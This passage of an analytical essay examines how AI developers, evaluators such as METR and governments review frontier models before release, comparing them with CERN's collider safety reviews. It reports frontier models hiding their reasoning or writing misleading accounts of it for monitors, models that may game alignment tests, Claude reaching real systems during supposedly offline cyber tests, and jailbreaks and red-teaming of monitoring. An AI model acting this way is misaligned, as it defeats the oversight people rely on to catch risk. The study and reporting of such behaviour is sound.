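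The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all the competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Neither rule requires a delay in the case that worries Anthropic most, when several companies are close in capability and at least one has weak protections. Anthropic could still pause voluntarily, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

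In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought that honesty about constraints was better than commitments a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still relied largely on what Anthropic chose to report about itself. A critic commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on LessWrong recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

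Anthropic's argument is strongest if a pause would have no effect on its rivals. It is weaker if a public commitment by one leading company makes others more willing to stop, because no company has a reason to stop first if each promises to stop only when the others do. There is little evidence on how rivals would react. The change does mean that outsiders can infer less about safety from a release. A release under the old policy implied that Anthropic believed it had met a fixed safety standard, whereas the new policy allows a release despite a high risk if Anthropic judges that the benefits justify it and explains why.

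The duty to explain improves on the collider reviews in one way. Kent wanted laboratories to argue openly that the benefits of an experiment justified its risk, and Anthropic must now state in every risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. However, Anthropic still makes that judgment itself, and it expects to receive many of the benefits.

### What the boards can do

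Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, so over time it could change who runs Anthropic, but it has much less power over a particular release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer regularly brief the trustees, consult them about changes to the policy and send them each risk report after approving it. The Trust can request an outside review, but the reviewers have about 30 days to comment, and the policy does not require a release to wait for them. The directors could presumably overrule the chief executive, as they could in any company, but they do not have to vote on a model unless the case for it relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

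The corresponding body at OpenAI is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It oversees the safeguard decisions that OpenAI's leadership makes on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's policy gives the Trust less power over a single model. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has a separate oversight role for models in the European Union.

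Each of these bodies gets most of its information about a model from the company's staff. This was less of a problem for CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, whose members could check the black-hole argument against published astronomy. OpenAI has started to let four outside groups conduct assessments on its premises, which may eventually give its committee a second source of information.

### Doubts among staff

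*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

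If this is right, it affects the evidence behind the companies' assessments as well as the models. OpenAI relies on monitoring at every stage and considers a model easier to monitor if it writes down its intentions. But a model that writes a false account of its reasoning could pass a test designed to catch it.

Some of the people Mills spoke to thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and some feared they would put profit before safety.

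An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more security work. In the replies as Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson disputed that staff had these doubts.

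The sources were anonymous, and an outsider cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree with them, but what they said is more informative than silence. Johnson argued that a particle physicist with private doubts about the LHC had strong reasons to keep quiet, and no one at CERN is known to have objected. Employees of AI companies have similar reasons, and their shares or salaries may also depend on the next model, yet some spoke to a reporter. Others have spoken openly, including Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote on X in September that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

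## What have outside evaluators been allowed to see, and what did they find?

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has probably seen more evidence about a frontier developer's risks than any other outside group. It reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times in 2026. It mostly agreed with the company's conclusions, but often found the arguments for them too weak.

Anthropic arranged these reviews itself. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one, but had not done so by the August 2026 risk report, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic does not seem to be buying a favourable opinion. METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its largest project at the company. Anthropic did give METR free tokens,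 the units in which developers measure the use of a model, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access and tokens. METR therefore depends on developers more for access than for money, and a developer that disliked its findings could withdraw that access.

### The reviews up to May 2026

The arrangement began with a trial in the summer of 2025, when Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts with and without the redactions, so it knew what the public version left out. It also warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

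In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic gave it a copy with five passages that the public version left out. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and explained how its two reviews differed (METR, 2026). Also in March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This was a more direct check than reading a report, because the tester could try things the company had not thought of.

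METR's May review covered the February risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

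METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. If METR had only said whether the conclusion was right, readers would not have learned how weak the report's argument was.

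Anthropic shared unpublished material and answered more than two dozen questions for METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The review did not consider whether Anthropic's omissions were justified. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published an updated review to cover the changes. But it advised readers to use the original review, which described the report as METR had first received it. This was sensible, since a reader who saw only the corrected version would have overrated Anthropic's first attempt.

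### The October review of misalignment risk

On 20 October METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought the claim was probably true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Anthropic's argument has several layers, as CERN's did. After the opening claim about covert capabilities, Anthropic's August report argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. If the argument depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, it will get weaker as they improve, even if the safeguards keep working. White dwarfs, by contrast, will be just as good evidence about the LHC in ten years.

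Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This is a serious criticism, because a test that gives the same result whether the risk is high or low provides very little evidence that the risk is low. Kent had made a similar criticism of the RHIC committee's argument from the Moon.

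The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because describing gaps in monitoring could help an attacker. But the public version made the monitoring look better than it was, and only someone who had read both versions could have known this.

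The review had a narrow basis. Its authors called it "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on the internal version of the risk report. They could judge whether the evidence in it supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described that evidence accurately or left something out of the internal version too. (Anthropic also included a review of the chapter by Claude, which is hardly an outside opinion.)

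### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced a different arrangement five days before that review came out. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It had recently signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, and had access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

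METR may publish what it finds, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto its findings. This is important because the company can no longer suppress a whole review. However, Anthropic can still require redactions in categories of sensitive information defined beforehand, and it decides for itself whether a passage belongs in one of them.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is fair about access but overstates METR's authority, because METR is there by invitation, while a bank cannot remove its government examiners. Anthropic seems to recognise part of the problem, since it has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of such evaluators.

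Closer access requires a company to trust an evaluator's security as well as its judgment, because the evaluator holds some of the company's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believed the attackers had not reached anything sensitive.

Preparing material for outside evaluators has already helped Anthropic find a mistake in its own review. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had examined them. The set contained a fourth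 incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

### The November assessment of research acceleration

METR's most detailed study of Anthropic is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR gathered its own evidence for this study, whereas in October it had reviewed Anthropic's argument:

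| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Was the risk from misalignment low in July 2026? | Are Anthropic's models improving faster, and is AI the reason? |
| Evidence | The internal risk report | Internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews |
| Effort | "Relatively lightweight" | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto it or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
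| Material redacted | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The right to redact anything non-public sounds broader than the fixed categories in the October arrangement, perhaps because METR had started this work in August. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

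Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Bot Mutiny reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

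Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The confidence interval therefore leaves out the uncertainty that comes from choosing what to measure.

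METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply as well to messier work.

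On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also found that the August report had understated the acceleration.

The private version of that report shows why. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the fuller version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that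 "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement correctly reported the central estimate, and Anthropic had some reason to think the true figure was lower. But it left out how close the estimate was to the line, which readers needed to know because the company's threshold also involved a doubling. Johnson had complained that CERN's official reports made the case for the LHC sound more certain than the technical paper did. The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in a similar way, but anyone could compare CERN's documents, whereas readers of Anthropic's report had to wait for METR.

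### What a reader can infer from hidden evidence

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be justified on safety grounds, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing how a leading company achieves it could spread the danger. But the same details are valuable trade secrets, which Anthropic would want to hide from competitors even if it had no concern about safety. Its stated reason fits both motives, so readers can't use it to tell which redactions safety required. CERN never had this difficulty because its safety evidence, such as the ages of white dwarfs, wouldn't help anyone build a rival collider faster.

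When METR bases a conclusion on redacted evidence, readers have to take its word for it. How far they can trust the conclusion depends on whether METR is competent and honest, whether Anthropic showed it a fair selection of evidence, and whether METR could have published the opposite result. METR's public criticisms are some evidence that it could have. For example, it reported that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested, which Anthropic would have preferred not to read. METR has to stay on good terms with Anthropic to keep its access, so its criticisms are somewhat more convincing than its agreement.

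A company's power to veto publication further weakens a reviewer's agreement as evidence, even if the company never uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer agrees with 90% of sound risk reports and 30% of unsound ones. A favourable review then triples the odds that a report is sound. Now suppose a developer privately commissions three independent reviews and publishes only a favourable one. At least one reviewer would agree with a sound report 99.9% of the time and with an unsound one 66% of the time, so the published review multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, but a reader who knows about a veto has to allow for it. Announcing each review before it starts would also help, since readers would notice if one never appeared.

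METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. The November assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Readers can therefore learn that METR relied on evidence they can't see, and sometimes roughly what kind, but not whether that evidence was good.

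Readers could better judge the redactions if they knew the reason for each one and whether the missing passage made the risk look higher or lower. METR disclosed the latter for the withheld monitoring examples. Someone other than Anthropic could also decide whether a passage belonged in a protected category. Publishing commercial secrets after a delay would be another check, since details of how a company trained a model probably lose much of their value within a year or two. A second evaluator with the same access could report whether it independently reached the same conclusion as the first.

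These measures might not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the study of how people might lose control of AI is too young for the kind of auditing that many propose. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game such tests. Researchers need to see the evidence to argue about what it means and develop standards for judging it.

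METR's experience supports this. Much of the redacted evidence in November had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. If the evidence had been clear, one trusted reader might have been a good substitute for the public. When evidence is ambiguous, the number of people with different assumptions who can examine it matters more, as the 2003 Study Group's reliance on Hawking radiation showed.

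### Other private evaluators

METR also tests models before release. In 2026 it published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Testing what one model can do is narrower than reviewing a risk report to judge whether the company's whole argument is sound.

An outside evaluator may need the developer's help to judge whether its own results are reliable. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That is reasonable if the answers were truthful, but part of the outside test still depended on trusting OpenAI.

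Anthropic also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and that they need to understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that access alone does not make an evaluation credible. According to EconoTimes, she thinks evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. She also warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree because they tested different systems.

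Private evaluators can make serious mistakes too. All four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have allowed

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have let outsiders publish a comparable review of its whole argument about risk. As of early November 2026, the only risk report reviews on METR's list of published work were of Anthropic's reports.

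OpenAI has let METR examine parts of its safety work. In 2025 METR reviewed the methods the company used to assess gpt-oss, its openly released model. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring for misalignment. They found new vulnerabilities and published their results in October 2026. METR also briefly investigated how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face break-in.

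METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closest to a full review at either company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside a company would start operating outside its control. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about their own controls on agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI at work. It organised its findings around what harm agents could do, why they might attempt it and whether they would have the opportunity.

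METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to backlist's aggregator page *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the public report noted otherwise. By that measure, readers of the pilot report were missing less than readers of the November assessment.

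Unlike in the Anthropic reviews, METR made its own case about the risk in the pilot instead of assessing a company's, so the companies could not choose the framing or leave out an awkward question. METR (2026) said the depth of access had let it put an upper bound on the risk without some of the caveats in its earlier work, and argued for regular assessments of whole companies. But the pilot covered only one kind of danger, from 16 February to 16 March, and did not test the reasoning OpenAI or Google DeepMind uses when deciding to release a model.

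## What do governments test or require before a model is released?

None of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union requires a developer to obtain a licence before it releases a frontier model. Public bodies test some models by agreement, and several laws oblige developers to publish or report their own findings. A few authorities can also restrict a model or press for its withdrawal. This was the position in December 2026:

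| | Testing before release | Duty to disclose | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary | No general duty | No licensing law, but the Commerce Department has used export controls |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary | None | None |
| European Union | Developers must test their own models | Report to the AI Office, sometimes with a public summary | The Commission can ask for a withdrawal and fine a developer that refuses |
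| California | None by the state | Published safety framework, and a report on each new model | None |
| New York | None by the state | Similar to California's, from January 2027 | None |

### The American framework

President Trump signed the main federal policy, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. This executive order told officials to design a voluntary process with three parts:

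1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar work.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

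Under the order, the 30 days end when the model is released to trusted partners, which may happen before public release. Some news reports, such as one by the trade publication PPC Land, described the period as ending at public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still comply. METR spent eleven weeks on its November assessment of Anthropic, though it was answering a harder question.

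The order defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities, so none of the three dangers in Anthropic's August risk report would by itself bring a model into the process. A model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking would presumably not be covered.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, also tests models. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions reports that CAISI works under separate voluntary agreements with five developers, and that the White House dropped an earlier draft of the order with a mandatory 90-day review. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. That clause limits what officials can do under the order, but not their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

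### The UK's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models before release by agreement with their developers. It checks whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it might escape its operators' control, and how well its safeguards resist attack.

The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand a model or delay a release. It said in 2024 that it would not designate any system as "safe". No law sets a minimum testing period, so it has whatever time the developer allows. In late 2024 it and CAISI's predecessor published joint reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and acknowledged in both that testing time had been limited. The institute publishes only selected results. Developers also describe its tests in their system cards,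 so the public sometimes learns a government's findings from the company whose model was tested.

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to most of the models it was set up to test.

### The EU's AI Act

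The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce those risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

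A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that stays out has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code goes further than American law on three points:

- **Outside evaluation:** A developer must have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as its own staff. It can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The developer chooses the evaluators, so this is a builder-appointed review.
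- **Reports to the AI Office:** The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It should receive a report on each one by the time the developer puts it on the European market, explaining why the developer considers the risks acceptable. In some cases the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later.
- **Redactions:** The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for any that national-security law requires. The developer publishes a summary only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken its safeguards.

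The last of these gives at least one public authority the full text, whereas in the United States METR has read Anthropic's unredacted reports only because Anthropic invited it to. The authority's access helps the public much less, and an American developer might have to withhold the results of its own government's classified tests from the AI Office.

The European Commission doesn't approve models in advance. If it has serious concerns about a model, it can demand access and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission had none of these powers when it wanted to examine Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials since April 2026. PPC Land reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement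 with Anthropic for access.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The transparency report they publish with each new model must include a summary of their risk assessment. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

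The law requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but it does not require outside review, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general could therefore take a developer to court over such statements in a report it wrote itself. Developers can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, provided they describe the kind of material removed, justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

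New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It likewise does not require outside review.

Congress could override both laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily pre-empt some state AI laws. Another federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would add independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press.

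### One model, several reviewers

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use, and smaller AI systems called classifiers stopped it from answering risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, starting with organisations that defend critical software. Several bodies looked at the model or were entitled to a report on it:

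| Body | What it saw | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| US government, before release | The safeguards | That testing had taken place |
| UK AI Security Institute | The model's cyber skills, safeguards, alignment and written reasoning | Anthropic's account in the system card |
| EU AI Office | Was due a model report under the code | A summary at most |
| State of California | No more than the public for the release itself | The system card |
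| Commerce Department, after release | A report by Amazon researchers on getting round the safeguards | Anthropic's description of that report |
| CAISI, after release | The original and the improved safeguards | A sentence in an Anthropic announcement |

Most of what the public learned about the model came from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 300 pages. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests in it, but outsiders also contributed, including METR, whose findings agreed with Anthropic's view that the model was not close to automating AI research.

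The most worrying result came from an exercise in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were general microbiologists and three specialised in plant disease. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' 16 hours of work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

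Six teams are too few to prove much, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance if the two groups were equally good. But specialists are normally expected to win, so even a tie suggests that the model made up for missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It added classifiers to Fable 5 to restrict advanced biological research and went ahead with the release.

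### The withdrawal of 12 June

Three days later, on 12 June, the US government intervened over cybersecurity. It sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

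The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

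Anthropic argued that this was not dangerous. Its staff found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model they tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, Fable 5 had given attackers nothing new. Outsiders would need Amazon's report, not just Anthropic's description of it, to repeat the comparison. Anthropic was also contesting an order that had just shut down its best product, and the government, which might have disputed its account, didn't publish the directive.

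Anthropic and officials then worked together for about two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it also flags harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the models had to be withdrawn. CAISI may have used a different standard from the officials who issued the directive, or Anthropic may have made CAISI's view sound more favorable than it was.

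On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He also wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Lutnick did not say what test the model had failed in June or passed two weeks later.

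There may not have been one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic pointed to a related gap, the lack of any standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting one based on four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do with the jailbreak than with tools that are already available?
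- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily could someone find it?

Anthropic says the technique in Amazon's report would score very low on the first question. A published scale of this kind would have let outsiders see whether the government disagreed about the facts or simply wanted a stricter standard. But the scale would apply to the same companies that are drafting it, so a government would need to check that they had not set its thresholds to suit themselves.

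Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it does so under a law with clear and transparent procedures. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power.

### Licensing in practice

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

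Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did, because the executive branch now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He thinks no developer could treat a government request as optional after what happened to Anthropic. His October analysis for Lawfare also uses "de facto licensing" in its title.

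Criticism has come from the right as well as from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), an analyst at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the order had really established an involuntary "licensing/preapproval regime". Tillipman (2026) pointed out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the government can also put pressure on companies through conditions in its contracts with them.

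Conner calls the withdrawal a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create a licensing requirement. Legally this seems too strong, because the Commerce Department acted under a different law. He is more persuasive about the practical effect, because OpenAI held back a finished model until the government approved it, as a licence would normally require. The evidence for a system covering every developer is weaker. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that in July Google gave the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, but giving early access is not the same as waiting for permission.

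An ordinary licensing system would also have published criteria and a way to appeal. Without them, Conner warns, an administration could favour a friendly company, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells people before allowing its release. He doesn't show that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict dangerous models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

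### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. According to Fortune (2026), the companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. The public does not know which models it covers, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for it to be published.

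Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It also asked which companies took part and what legal authority the framework rested on. Allen (2026) writes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group sued on 1 September to enforce the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to hand over the key documents.

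The refusal came in a letter of 30 October with an index of what the government was withholding. As Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes it, the index covers 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order of 24 May, also seven pages, is the record that the government cites on its legal authority.
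- The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that it had drawn the partners' names from companies' confidential customer lists. The national security argument makes sense for the tests, since publishing them could show developers how to game them and attackers which skills matter. It is less convincing for the rules about who decides, how long they have and what a developer can do if it disagrees. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified and publishing a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would at least know whether the government was reviewing them.

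The first message is dated the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the partial return of Mythos 5, more than a month before the framework was finished. The government was therefore clearing partners for early access before it had settled the rules for doing so. The court can decide whether the records must stay secret, but it will not rule on whether the reviews were sound, just as no court ruled on the physics of the LHC.

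## Which features of CERN's review could be adopted for AI?

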